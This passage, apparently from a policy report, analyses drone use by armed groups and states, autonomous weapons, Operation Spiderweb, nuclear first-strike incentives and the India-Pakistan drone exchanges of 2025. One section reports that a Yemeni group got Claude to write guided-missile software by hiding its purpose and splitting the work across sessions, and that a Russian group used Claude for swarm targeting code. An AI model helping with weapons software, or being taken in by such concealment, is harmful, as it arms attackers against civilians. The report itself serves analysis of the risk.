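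Ukrainian officials have made conflicting statements about helping Tuareg rebels in Mali. In July 2024 the rebels fought Russian mercenaries and Malian soldiers near Tinzaouaten, and in early August they said they had killed at least 84 of the Russians and 47 of the Malians. A spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence said in July that the rebels had received the information they needed, and Mali broke off diplomatic relations with Ukraine. Later that year the Ukrainian foreign ministry denied supplying drones, according to TRT Global's *Ukraine denies supplying drones to Tuareg separatists in Mali*. In September 2026 CNN reported that about 15 Ukrainian drone specialists were working with the FLA, one of whom claimed to have helped capture Kidal. In November the ministry again rejected the accusations, saying that Mali and Niger had offered no credible evidence and were echoing Russian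 propaganda, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Foreign Affairs has denied accusations by Mali*.

The evidence is strongest for the training in 2023, because the people who received it describe it despite having reasons to play it down. A diplomat in the region told AFP that the FLA understates Ukrainian help to avoid trouble for Mauritania, where FLA leaders have a rear base. Reuters, however, could not establish who organised the course. The evidence that Ukraine supplied drones is weaker. The same diplomat says it did, and AFP cites a Carnegie Endowment study that dates the deliveries from early 2024. Kyiv and the FLA both deny it, and the FLA does not need a state to supply such drones if it can buy them from smugglers.

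Denton (2026) points out in *Rebels Use Ukrainian Drone Tactics to Fight Russians in Mali* that there is no evidence that Ukraine has helped JNIM, but the skills may have reached the group through the FLA. According to AGI's *Come i droni stanno cambiando la guerra in Sahel* (2025), the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, believes that joint operations with the FLA and recruits from it probably accelerated JNIM's drone programme. A sponsor has little control over whom its trainees go on to teach.

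### Home-built drones in Myanmar

The groups fighting Myanmar's military government, which seized power in 2021, assemble many of their drones themselves. They began in December 2021 by adding small explosives to drones made for photography and farming. Later they used commercial parts to build drones with longer range and heavier payloads. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by these groups in over 600 places. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, attributes the drones' rapid spread to commercial components, open-source knowledge, improvised production and loose networks through which groups share what they learn. One organisation, Shar Htoo Waw, trains drone units and gives them materials.

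Drones served as an air force for armed groups in Myanmar that had no jets or helicopters. In late 2023 an alliance of these groups used drones in an offensive that captured a large part of northern Shan state. Bigger attacks on well-defended targets were harder. In November 2024 resistance groups sent 24 drones against an airbase and an army base at Meiktila. They spent nearly a year planning the operation and lost a dozen drones in trials and the attack.

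The government then regained much of the advantage it had lost in the air. It installed jammers at almost all its major bases, asked China to block exports of drone parts and reportedly had importers arrested. China also closed some border crossings. A farm drone that cost $3,000 in 2023 cost about $6,250 by 2025. One small group in the Sagaing region went back to fighting on the ground after jammers brought down seven of its drones. Resistance fighters acknowledged that they were losing their advantage, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). In the first eight weeks of 2026, the government carried out 40 of the 55 drone strike events recorded in Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar*.

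Myanmar's military had owned drones since 2014, but the rebels were the first to rely on them heavily in this war. By 2025 the government had largely caught up, with foreign help that the rebels could not get. It could buy military drones openly, and it obtained training support from China and Russia in early 2024.

### Iranian support for the Houthis

The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, developed long-range drones with technical and logistical support from Iran and used them against Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. In *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, Paterson and Khalil (2026) judge the Houthi programme superior in range and complexity to that of Islamic State, which pioneered the use of shop-bought drones by insurgents.

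The Houthis may now be helping other groups in turn. ADF Magazine reports that al-Shabaab and Islamic State's Somali branch are working with them to develop drones. The report describes cooperation but does not document any delivery of armed drones, and its publisher is part of a military that bombs both Somali groups. If the report is correct, Iranian know-how may be spreading to people Iran would not have chosen to arm, since Islamic State has carried out attacks inside Iran.

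### Who steers these drones

The FLA's pilots watch the drone's camera feed through a headset and fly the drone into the target. Some steer through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. JNIM mostly uses drones that drop a bomb and fly back. In Myanmar, rebel drones crash, hover or return home when a jammer breaks the connection, which shows that they depend on an operator. Houthi-type long-range drones generally fly to coordinates entered before launch, so they are not autonomous weapons either.

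A few reports suggest something more advanced. The Policy Center for the New South says that JNIM uses offline AI to plan flight paths and avoid jamming, but this leaves the choice of target to people. Asharq Al-Awsat mentions a July 2026 study which found that militants in Nigeria regularly used AI for planning and production, from battlefield strategy to making explosives. The last report concerns a government's drones rather than an armed group's. ACLED writes that the Myanmar military's one-way attack drones hover, identify targets and launch their own attacks. Taken literally, this describes an autonomous weapon, but the same words could describe a loitering munition with a pilot, and ACLED gives no evidence about the software.

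Armed groups have reasons to want autonomy. Jamming helped push Russia towards drones that need no pilot, and it has badly hurt Myanmar's rebels. JNIM also has too few skilled operators, according to a study the Policy Center published in July 2026. But Paterson and Khalil said in March 2026 that autonomous navigation takes advanced coding, testing facilities and specialist knowledge, whereas almost anyone can learn 3D printing. Six months later an AI company published evidence that the coding, at least, was becoming easier to obtain.

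### How a group in Yemen used Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, disclosed that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude to develop software for guided weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes three projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missile variants. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers and ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it.

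The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude to help work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon, and it does not identify them. Mint's *Anthropic finds Claude AI-assisted missile development activity in Yemen* notes that the Houthis operate in the area, which makes a connection plausible but does not prove one. Anthropic also does not say that any of these weapons would have chosen its own targets, so the case is evidence about who can now write weapons software but provides little evidence about autonomy.

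Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) measured the same change in simulation. Its researchers had several AI models write software to guide a simulated drone to a vehicle. The best model succeeded in 20 percent of launches, and no model could reliably handle the hardest conditions. The researchers expect that more groups will be able to develop precise weapons as a shortage of expert programmers stops holding them back. Materials and manufacturing equipment remain an important constraint, and simulation cannot replace tests with real hardware.

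The Yemeni group fits that description. It already had hardware and some expertise, and it used AI for the programming, but it still could not make its rocket work. Programming, the obstacle it overcame, is also the one shrinking fastest. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that models a year earlier would not have been as good at improving drone or missile software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

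Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that run offline without Claude. Groups can also use models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The best one Anthropic tested on the drone task succeeded in fewer than 2 percent of launches, so for now losing access to the leading models is a real setback. But a company cannot ban people from using downloaded models, and these models will improve.

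### Why it matters who launched a drone

A government has to know who attacked it if it wants to deter attacks or retaliate without starting a war with the wrong party. Small drones make this difficult even in peacetime and on a country's own territory. Paterson and Khalil report about 350 drone intrusions over 100 military installations in the United States in 2024, and say that weeks of investigation failed to identify the operators.

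A government at war may retaliate for an attack without waiting for an investigation. In February 2026 a drone attacked a passenger aircraft at Myitkyina airport in northern Myanmar. The government blamed the Kachin Independence Army, an ethnic armed group, and allied local militias. It retaliated with drone strikes near the group's headquarters and air strikes across five townships where the group's brigades are active. Because the two sides were already at war, even an uncertain or mistaken accusation could lead to more bombing.

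State sponsors add a second uncertainty. Ukraine wants to hurt Russian forces in Mali cheaply and far from its own front, and it can deny involvement while its officials hint at it. In September 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, President Zelensky's chief of staff and a former intelligence chief, posted a photograph of four white men with blurred faces among armed men in a desert. This ambiguity may lead the victim to blame the sponsor for more than it did. Russia and Mali accused Kyiv of a role in the violence of April 2026, in which JNIM killed the defence minister, although nothing connects Ukraine to JNIM. Niger's prime minister has accused both France and Ukraine of directing armed groups along his country's borders.

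Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso have so far responded to Ukraine with diplomacy, breaking off relations and taking the matter to the UN Security Council. They also have no practical way to attack Ukraine. Two hostile neighbours with missiles and troops on a shared border could attack each other, and an armed group that wanted them to fight could exploit that. It would only need to attack one state with a drone that the state mistook for its neighbour's. That mistake is easier to make when states and armed groups build drones from the same commercial parts. This would be catalytic escalation by a much simpler method than the deception of early-warning software that Horowitz described. No drone attack by an armed group is known to have started a war between two states.

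Remotely piloted drones already cause all these problems. Autonomy would make the problems somewhat worse, because an investigator would have no radio signal to trace to the operator, and the people who launched the drone could be far away when it struck. A fibre-optic cable also removes the radio signal, but it keeps the pilot within a cable's length of the target.

### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

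The computer scientist Stuart Russell predicts that small autonomous weapons will let armed groups kill on a huge scale. In November 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones hunt down politicians and students. Someone with a rifle or a remotely piloted drone can attack only a few people at a time. Russell argues that because autonomous weapons need no operators, a handful of people could launch as many as they can afford, and that the weapons could pick out victims by sex, age or appearance. He therefore regards them as weapons of mass destruction that would be far cheaper than nuclear ones.

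Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive on autonomy, replied the next month in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. He took small drone attacks by terrorists seriously but thought the film's mass attacks far-fetched. They could happen, he argued, only if governments mass-produced such weapons, failed to keep them from terrorists and had no effective defence, and if the terrorists managed to organise a very large coordinated attack. Russell and three colleagues published a rebuttal in January 2018. They disagreed with Scharre mainly about supply and defence, and there is now evidence on both.

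Death tolls so far support Scharre's view. Researchers at NCITE, an American centre for the study of terrorism, counted 221 armed drone attacks by cartels and other criminal groups in Mexico between 2021 and 2025. Only 27 of these attacks were fatal, and they killed 77 people in total (Small Wars Journal, 2026). In Sudan, drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025 alone, according to ACLED figures in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). The Sudanese army gets its drones from several foreign states, and its paramilitary opponents get theirs through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. Killing on that scale has depended on governments to supply the weapons and has not required autonomy.

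Scharre's doubts about mass production have held up less well. Russia already launches thousands of cheap attack drones, and some, like those at Zaporizhzhia, choose their own final target. Those drones seem to have been targeting objects, not people, but Anthropic's disclosure also describes a small group in Russia, probably freelancers, who tried to build something closer to the film. They used Claude to develop a drone swarm whose software could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The group tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no flight. Anthropic could not verify the group's claim that it had state funding.

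Controls on supply have a mixed record. In Myanmar, drone prices doubled when China and the military government restricted the trade, so a determined neighbour can make drones scarcer. Nigeria's import rules had much less effect, and ACLED has steadily added new groups to its count, which suggests that Nigeria is the more typical case. These cases involve ordinary commercial drones. There is no public evidence that a state's finished autonomous weapons have reached an armed group, which is the failure of control that would matter most for Scharre's argument.

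Jamming, the defence with the best record, would not stop an autonomous drone, so the evidence that seems to help Scharre most is weaker than it looks. Jammers have protected bases in Myanmar because the rebels' drones need a link to their pilots, which an autonomous drone does not have. Nets, guns and interceptors could still work. However, Paterson and Khalil point out that each system covers only a small area, while the possible civilian targets include every large gathering and much of a country's infrastructure. Governments can defend a few hundred important sites this way, but Russell's scenario involves attacks on people anywhere.

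JNIM's shortage of operators also supports Russell's reasoning, because autonomy would remove that limit. A large attack would still need explosives, transport, launch sites and people who can secretly prepare hundreds of aircraft, and Myanmar's rebels needed almost a year to prepare 24. An armed group is therefore unlikely to build the force in Russell's film from parts. It could more plausibly get such a force from a government that already mass-produces autonomous drones and wants a deniable way to hurt an enemy.

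## Ukraine's drone strike on Russia's nuclear bombers

On 1 June 2025, small drones flew out of lorries near Russian air bases and attacked the bombers there, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had spent 18 months preparing the operation, which it called Spiderweb. Altmann and Sauer had worried in 2017 that cheap swarms would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous about a surprise attack. Spiderweb is the closest real case to what they feared, although human pilots flew the drones.

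### The drones, the bases and the damage

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, set up a front company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, bought five lorries and hired local drivers, who did not know what they were carrying. The SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, says in the agency's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis between human intelligence* that his agents got 150 drones into Russia and left the country before the attack. Ukraine usually says that 117 drones were used in the attack. Some of the others may have been in a lorry that never arrived. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence intelligence company Janes, says that munitions exploded on the way to Ukrainka, a bomber base in Russia's far east.

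The drones reached four other bases. Olenya, in the Arctic, is about 1,900 kilometres from Ukraine, and Belaya, in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres away. Dyagilevo and Ivanovo are much closer. Russia had relied on distance to protect the remote bases, but distance gives no protection against drones launched from a lay-by outside the airfield.

Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, or 34 percent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. Independent estimates are much lower. Janes compared videos with satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The 12 destroyed were seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four smaller Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport plane. American officials thought the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). Liang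 (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, places all the confirmed losses at Belaya and Olenya and finds no evidence that Ukraine destroyed a Tu-160, Russia's most modern bomber, although Maliuk had listed that type.

Eleven bombers are about 9 percent of the 126 that Russia was thought to have, but many of the 126 could not fly. *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) cites a Financial Times estimate that the drones destroyed or damaged about 20 percent of the long-range aircraft that were ready for operations. Russia builds about one strategic bomber a year.

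### How much the software decided

Most of the evidence suggests that people piloted the drones remotely. Maliuk says that the SBU's best drone operators gathered at a control point on the day of the strike. Footage released by Ukraine shows software that lets a remote pilot control a drone over mobile-phone networks and can also fly it to preset points automatically. Janes thinks the drones probably flew automatically to the bases, where the operators took over and steered them into particular aircraft.

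The claims about AI come largely from one SBU statement. It said some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route using AI, and detonated on reaching "a specifically designated target". Commentators drew broader conclusions from it. OSW (2025), a Polish government-funded research centre, reported that the drones had AI-based guidance and called the attack the first mass deployment of such weapons. In CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, Masao Dahlgren and Lachlan MacKenzie wrote that the drones located and struck targets independently.

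Their colleague Kateryna Bondar is more careful in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. She says the operation was not fully autonomous and that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike. But she thinks image-recognition software, reportedly trained on old Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums, probably helped the operators aim. Federico Borsari of CEPA, a Washington think tank, says this is possible but knows of no direct evidence.

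Bondar's account fits what the SBU said better. If a person had designated the aircraft, the software was finishing an attack that a person had ordered, much as the tracking lock does on an ordinary Molniya. Only a drone that lost its signal and then selected a target from among the parked bombers would have been an autonomous weapon, and the SBU did not say this happened. Either way, the surprise came from the hiding place, the price of the drones and the short flight, all of which human pilots could exploit.

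### Russia's muted response

The Kremlin said little at first. On 3 June its spokesman said that President Putin knew of the "incident" and that an investigation had begun. The next day Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov urged London and Washington to help prevent escalation, while other officials said that military options were "on the table", according to The Moscow Times (2025). President Trump said that Putin had told him by telephone that he would have to respond, as reported in The Kyiv Independent's *Putin 'will have to respond' to Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers*.

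On the night of 5 June Russia attacked Kyiv and other cities with 407 drones and 45 missiles, according to Ukrainian figures in CGTN (2025). The Russian defence ministry presented this as its response. It does not look like much of an escalation, since Russia had launched 472 drones the night before Spiderweb. Dahlgren and MacKenzie, writing within days of the attack, saw no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture.

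Some people had expected worse. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking part of a country's "national survival system" sharply raised the risk. Russia's nuclear doctrine also seems to cover the strike, since it allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical military infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". Dahlgren and MacKenzie think Spiderweb met this condition. Pavel Podvig, who directs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, disagrees in Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025), arguing that bombers play "at best a supporting role" in Russian plans for retaliation.

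The small scale of the losses supports Podvig's view. Russia deploys about 700 missiles and heavy bombers for strategic nuclear weapons, and the seven Tu-95MS bombers it lost were about 1 percent of them. Fabian Hoffmann, in *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* (2025), doubts that Russia expects its bombers to survive a full-scale nuclear war. Russia's ability to retaliate rests on submarines and road-mobile missiles, which Ukraine had not hit.

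Starchak argues that Russia had in practice turned the bombers into conventional weapons, and so into legitimate targets, by using them to fire cruise missiles at Syria and then Ukraine. Podvig noticed that Ukraine seemed to attack only the types that were bombing it. That restraint may have been partly accidental, given the failed attack on Ukrainka.

Ukraine's use of its own drones probably mattered too. Dahlgren and MacKenzie find that Moscow has reacted mildly when Ukraine hit nuclear-capable aircraft with Ukrainian weapons and more strongly when it saw Western involvement. In November 2024, after Ukraine had fired Western missiles into Russia, Russia launched a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads. British and American officials said they did not know about Spiderweb in advance.

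Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council thinks that analysts exaggerate the danger of nuclear escalation from conventional attacks on nuclear forces, and that Spiderweb is further evidence for his view. That evidence covers only bombers, the least sensitive part of Russia's arsenal. Gough (2025), in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*, worries that Kyiv might draw the same conclusion and attack missile silos or submarine bases, where the Russian response could be quite different. He adds that inflated damage reports could create pressure to escalate even when the real damage is modest. Western media repeated the figure of more than 40 aircraft before anyone had checked it, though this time Russian officials played the attack down.

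Ukraine also claimed responsibility at once, so Russia did not face the usual difficulty of tracing small drones. Starchak asks how a nuclear power would identify the attacker if nobody claimed responsibility.

### When striking first looks sensible

Spiderweb shows why some weapons attract a first strike, although it was not pre-emption in the usual sense because Russia and Ukraine had been at war for more than three years. A parked bomber is valuable, easily damaged and unable to defend itself, but once airborne, it can launch a salvo of cruise missiles. A German general, Christian Freuding, said the drones hit some aircraft as they were being readied for attacks on Ukraine, according to StratNews Global's *Germany Says Ukrainian Strike Damaged 10% Of Russia’s Strategic Bombers*.

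In a simple model, a government in a crisis must either attack now or wait. The harm to it is 0 if peace continues, *a* if it strikes first and *b* if it is struck first, where *a* includes whatever the enemy can still do in return. If the government thinks the enemy will attack with probability *p*, the expected harm from waiting is *p* × *b*. Striking first looks better when *a* is less than *p* × *b*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

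| Situation | *a* | *b* | Strike if the chance of being attacked exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Cheap surprise weapons | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Enemy has secure retaliatory forces | 90 | 100 | 90% |

The numbers are only illustrative. A government that puts the chance of attack at 40 percent waits in the first and third situations and strikes in the second, although neither side has become more hostile. In quiet times, when the estimate might be 1 percent, the government waits in all three. Surprise weapons are therefore most dangerous in a crisis that has already begun.

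The weapons also affect the estimate *p*. If both sides have them, each knows that the other will now attack on weaker suspicion, which gives each more reason to suspect an attack. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

It also matters whose forces are vulnerable. The harm a state would suffer after striking first depends mainly on how much of the enemy's force would survive, while the harm it would suffer from being struck first depends partly on how much of its own force would survive. Putting bombers in hardened shelters can therefore give both governments less reason to strike first, because the enemy has less to gain from attacking and the owner has less to lose by waiting.

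Russia had not done this. After earlier attacks on the bombers' main western base, it had moved them to Belaya and Olenya, two of only four airfields that Starchak considers suitable as permanent bases for them. They stood in the open, partly because military planners assumed that nobody would dare attack nuclear aircraft. Some commentators blamed New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, for keeping the bombers visible to satellites, but Podvig points out that the treaty allowed hangars.

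The model allows only two choices, but a real government can also disperse its forces, raise its alert level, negotiate or call the other side. A real government does not know *a* or *b* precisely, and its estimate of *p* may come from a faulty sensor or a frightened adviser. Keeping the peace also has a downside for a government that expects to be weaker next year. The model does not include time, so it leaves out the pressure to decide quickly. It also treats a nuclear war as one more loss to average, whereas many leaders would refuse to start one whatever the odds.

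Autonomy would affect the model mainly through *a*. Spiderweb needed pilots and a mobile network that Russia could have switched off. An attacker whose drones needed neither would have a better chance of a successful first strike.

### Israel's drones inside Iran

Israel used a similar method to open a war twelve days after Spiderweb. On 13 June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and military leadership. Israeli officials said that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had smuggled explosive drones into Iran well in advance and launched them from a hidden base near Tehran to strike missile launchers that threatened Israel. Other weapons hidden in Iran struck air defences as Israeli aircraft approached.

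Surprise helped Israel kill several of Iran's most senior commanders in the first hours and get through twelve days of war without losing a crewed aircraft. Iran still fired more than 500 ballistic missiles, which killed around 30 people in Israel. In the model's terms, Israel had made *a* small but could not make it zero.

Israel called the attack pre-emptive, but its main stated fear was a future Iranian nuclear weapon rather than an imminent attack. Strategists usually call such a war preventive. The case has limited bearing on nuclear rivals, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and little is publicly known about how the smuggled drones found their targets. Other governments can learn from it that weapons hidden in an enemy's country can help win the first day of a war.

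Air forces have been slow to respond to this danger. Henry Patton and Noah Greene of CEPA, writing a year after Spiderweb, point out that American tankers and radar aircraft parked in the open were hit during the 2026 war with Iran. They doubt that Ukraine could easily repeat an operation on that scale, because Spiderweb took more than a year of spycraft and Russia is now better prepared, but they think smaller attacks are quite possible.

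### Could drones find mobile missiles?

Bombers on a runway are the easiest nuclear weapons to find. If drones could also find missiles on road vehicles and in submarines, the 90 percent threshold in the model would start to fall. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones might find missiles on land. They could watch the areas where launch vehicles operate, and software could combine their images with other intelligence quickly enough to track the vehicles almost in real time.

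Horowitz is sceptical because a launcher that has been located may drive off before the information reaches a weapon and the weapon reaches the launcher. An attacker would have to solve this problem for nearly every launcher at the same time, across a large country, while the defender was trying to hide them. If even a few survived, they could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

Conventional wars suggest that mobile missile launchers are becoming easier to hunt. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed a single Iraqi mobile missile launcher. In November 2026 Ukraine's defence minister said that his forces had struck 16 Russian ballistic-missile launchers over the past several months, according to Reuters' *Ukraine says it struck a major Russian air base, damaging five planes*. But those launchers fire at Ukraine repeatedly,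 and each launch helps to reveal where they are. A vehicle carrying an intercontinental missile can stay hidden far from any front and need never fire before a nuclear war. Destroying a whole force within minutes would also be much harder than hitting 16 launchers over several months.

Nuclear-armed submarines and mobile missiles are easier to attack in port and in garrison, where they spend much of their time. Starchak warns that these locations are known and that operations like Spiderweb could target them. Hoffmann thinks that destroying even one missile submarine in dock would cross a threshold that the strike on the bombers did not. A country could protect these forces by sending the submarines to sea and the launchers into the forest when a crisis begins, but it would also do this if it were preparing to attack.

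### Could drones find submarines?

Submarines on patrol are the hardest nuclear weapons to find, and for several nuclear powers they are the main guarantee of retaliation. Horowitz describes two ways AI might expose them. Navies could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to detect submarines passing through. Software could also become better than people at deciding where to search and following a faint contact. An American naval research programme, Task Force Ocean, collected ocean data partly for this purpose.

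The physical obstacles are severe. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so an underwater drone that detects a submarine cannot easily report it. A small vehicle also has little room for batteries and sensors, yet it must be quiet and stay out for a long time. British and Chinese submarines have to leave through known passages, but Horowitz argues that watching even these would take so many sensors that a navy would first need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

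Navies could track individual missile submarines long before modern AI. In 1969 the American submarine *Lapon* followed a Soviet one for 47 days. But in 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. There is no public evidence that any navy can continuously follow all of a major rival's missile submarines. Britain, however, normally has only one on patrol, so an enemy could threaten its deterrent by tracking that one submarine.

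A navy that could track submarines with underwater drones would keep it secret, so the lack of public evidence is only limited reassurance. Even the government that owns the submarines cannot prove that nobody is following them. A rival's visible investment in underwater drones could make that government anxious well before the drones worked.

Some analysts would welcome that anxiety. Massa suggests that drones could help the United States threaten China's growing nuclear arsenal, so Washington would need to add fewer nuclear weapons. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific*, Chinese strategists have been debating the effect of drones on nuclear survivability for years. Massa's proposal might limit the US buildup, but it would also give Beijing more reason to fear a first strike, and China could respond by building more missiles or preparing to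 launch them sooner.

### Nuclear weapons without a crew

Another response to vulnerability is to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle more like a giant torpedo than a submarine, is meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Putin described it publicly in 2018, and for years outsiders argued about whether it existed. In October 2025 he said Russia had launched one from a submarine and run its reactor for the first time.

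Uncrewed nuclear weapons are attractive because they could stay deployed for a long time. In theory, a Poseidon could wait near an enemy's coast for years, and an uncrewed bomber that refuelled in the air could stay up for weeks. Horowitz acknowledges that this could strengthen strategic stability, especially for a country with few nuclear weapons, because some of them would always be away from their bases. In the model, such weapons would make attacking that country first less worthwhile.

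An uncrewed vehicle could have an accident or escape its operators' control. It would have no crew to notice a fault, and the poor communications that protect a submarine would also make the vehicle hard to recall. Poseidon would be an autonomous weapon only if its operators sent it out to wait and let its software decide when to attack.

The United States considered an uncrewed version of its new B-21 bomber and decided against it. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general then in charge of US bombers, said he liked having "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

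### Who will take risks with automation

Horowitz attributes such differences to how confident a state is that it could retaliate. Automating parts of a nuclear force can make it faster and give it more endurance, but also make it somewhat less reliable. A government that trusts its second-strike capability gains little from automation, because it can absorb an attack, find out what happened and then decide. The higher risk of error may be acceptable to a government that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes, because automation gives it a better chance of retaliating.

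This fits what governments have said. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 it agreed with China that people should control such decisions. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted, since they may see their arsenals as vulnerable. He thinks Russia is interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons because it sees its conventional forces as weaker than those of the United States and so relies more on its nuclear forces.

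A large arsenal does not by itself make a government confident that it could retaliate. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it built Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. According to most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Historians still disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

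If Horowitz is right, the average nuclear power may be careful, but risky automation will be concentrated in the states least able to tolerate a mistake, and one bad decision by one of them could start a nuclear war. These states tend to have small arsenals and little warning time. They may also have less money for testing, and they would be removing the people who have caught false alarms in the past. Horowitz's other arguments strengthen this objection. He thinks autocrats who distrust their officers may want software to carry out their orders, and that insecure states will be less willing to promise human control over launches.

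The confident states also affect how insecure the others feel. Even if it were never used, an American system for tracking mobile launchers could lead North Korea to delegate launch authority in advance or automate part of its response. This could happen however cautious Washington's own nuclear command was.

Spiderweb struck a state whose nuclear forces are among the more secure. Because its submarines and mobile missiles were untouched, Russia could lose eleven bombers, take days to respond, and then do so with the kind of air raid it was already carrying out. A country that kept most of its nuclear weapons at a few bases, and saw drones rising outside several of them at once, would have much less reason to delay its response.

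## The drone exchanges between India and Pakistan in May 2025

In May 2025, three weeks before Spiderweb, India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked each other with large numbers of drones for the first time. They also used missiles, aircraft and artillery in four days of fighting, which *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) describes as the worst direct violence between them since the Kargil War of 1999. On one view, the drones let each government retaliate without forcing the other into a larger response. On another, they drew the fighting towards air bases, including one near the offices that plan Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons.

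The fullest day-by-day account is the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), which the political scientist Christopher Clary wrote within three weeks of the ceasefire. He warns that disinformation was exceptionally heavy and that more unsupported claims came from Pakistan than from India.

### From militant camps to air bases

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called the attack a false flag operation.

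Shortly after one in the morning on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. Seven were in or near Kashmir, where the army reportedly used guided artillery and drones. India used cruise missiles against the other two, which were in cities in the Pakistani heartland. India stressed that it had avoided military targets. Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, while India claimed to have killed more than 100 terrorists. Pakistani forces fired on the Indian jets and, in Clary's reading of the evidence, shot down up to four. He found no sign that crewed aircraft from either side entered the other's airspace during the four days.

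The drone exchanges began that night. At an official briefing the next day, India accused Pakistan of sending drones and missiles at military targets in 15 places (Consulate General of India in Istanbul, *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR (May 08, 2025)*, 2025). Pakistan denied it. Videos and witness accounts show Indian air defences firing heavily, so Clary treats the raid as real, although he found no pictures of drone wreckage in India from that morning or the next.

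On the morning of 8 May India sent drones against Pakistani air-defence radars. The drones included the Harop and reportedly the older Harpy, both Israeli-made loitering munitions, along with British-made target drones that probably served as decoys. India said it had knocked out an air-defence system in Lahore. Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops, according to Dawn's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan* (2025), but admitted that another drone had injured four soldiers and damaged equipment near Lahore. It also reported one civilian death, in Sindh province. A year later, Dawn's *Drone warfare escalates Pakistan-India conflict* (2026) attributed "scores of deaths and casualties" to that day's drones, which conflicts with the military's account at the time.

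The exchange the following night was similar but larger. At a briefing on 9 May, Indian officers said Pakistan had used 300 to 400 drones and that the first wreckage they examined came from the Songar, a Turkish model (transcript, Embassy of India in Rabat, 2025). They thought the drones were meant to test India's air defences and gather intelligence. Indian newspapers later described most of them as cheap and basic. India again sent armed drones against Pakistani air-defence sites and said one destroyed a radar.

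The two sides' figures are hard to compare, because the attacker usually gave no number or denied the attack.

| Attack | Attacker's account | Defender's account |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, night of 7–8 May | Denied | Drones and missiles at 15 places |
| India, 8 May | Air-defence radars at "a number of locations" | 29 drones shot down by evening |
| Pakistan, night of 8–9 May | Denied | 300 to 400 drones at 36 places |
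| India, night of 8–9 May | Armed drones at four air-defence sites | 48 drones shot down |
| Pakistan, night of 9–10 May | Missiles and drones at 26 military targets | Attacks at more than 26 places |

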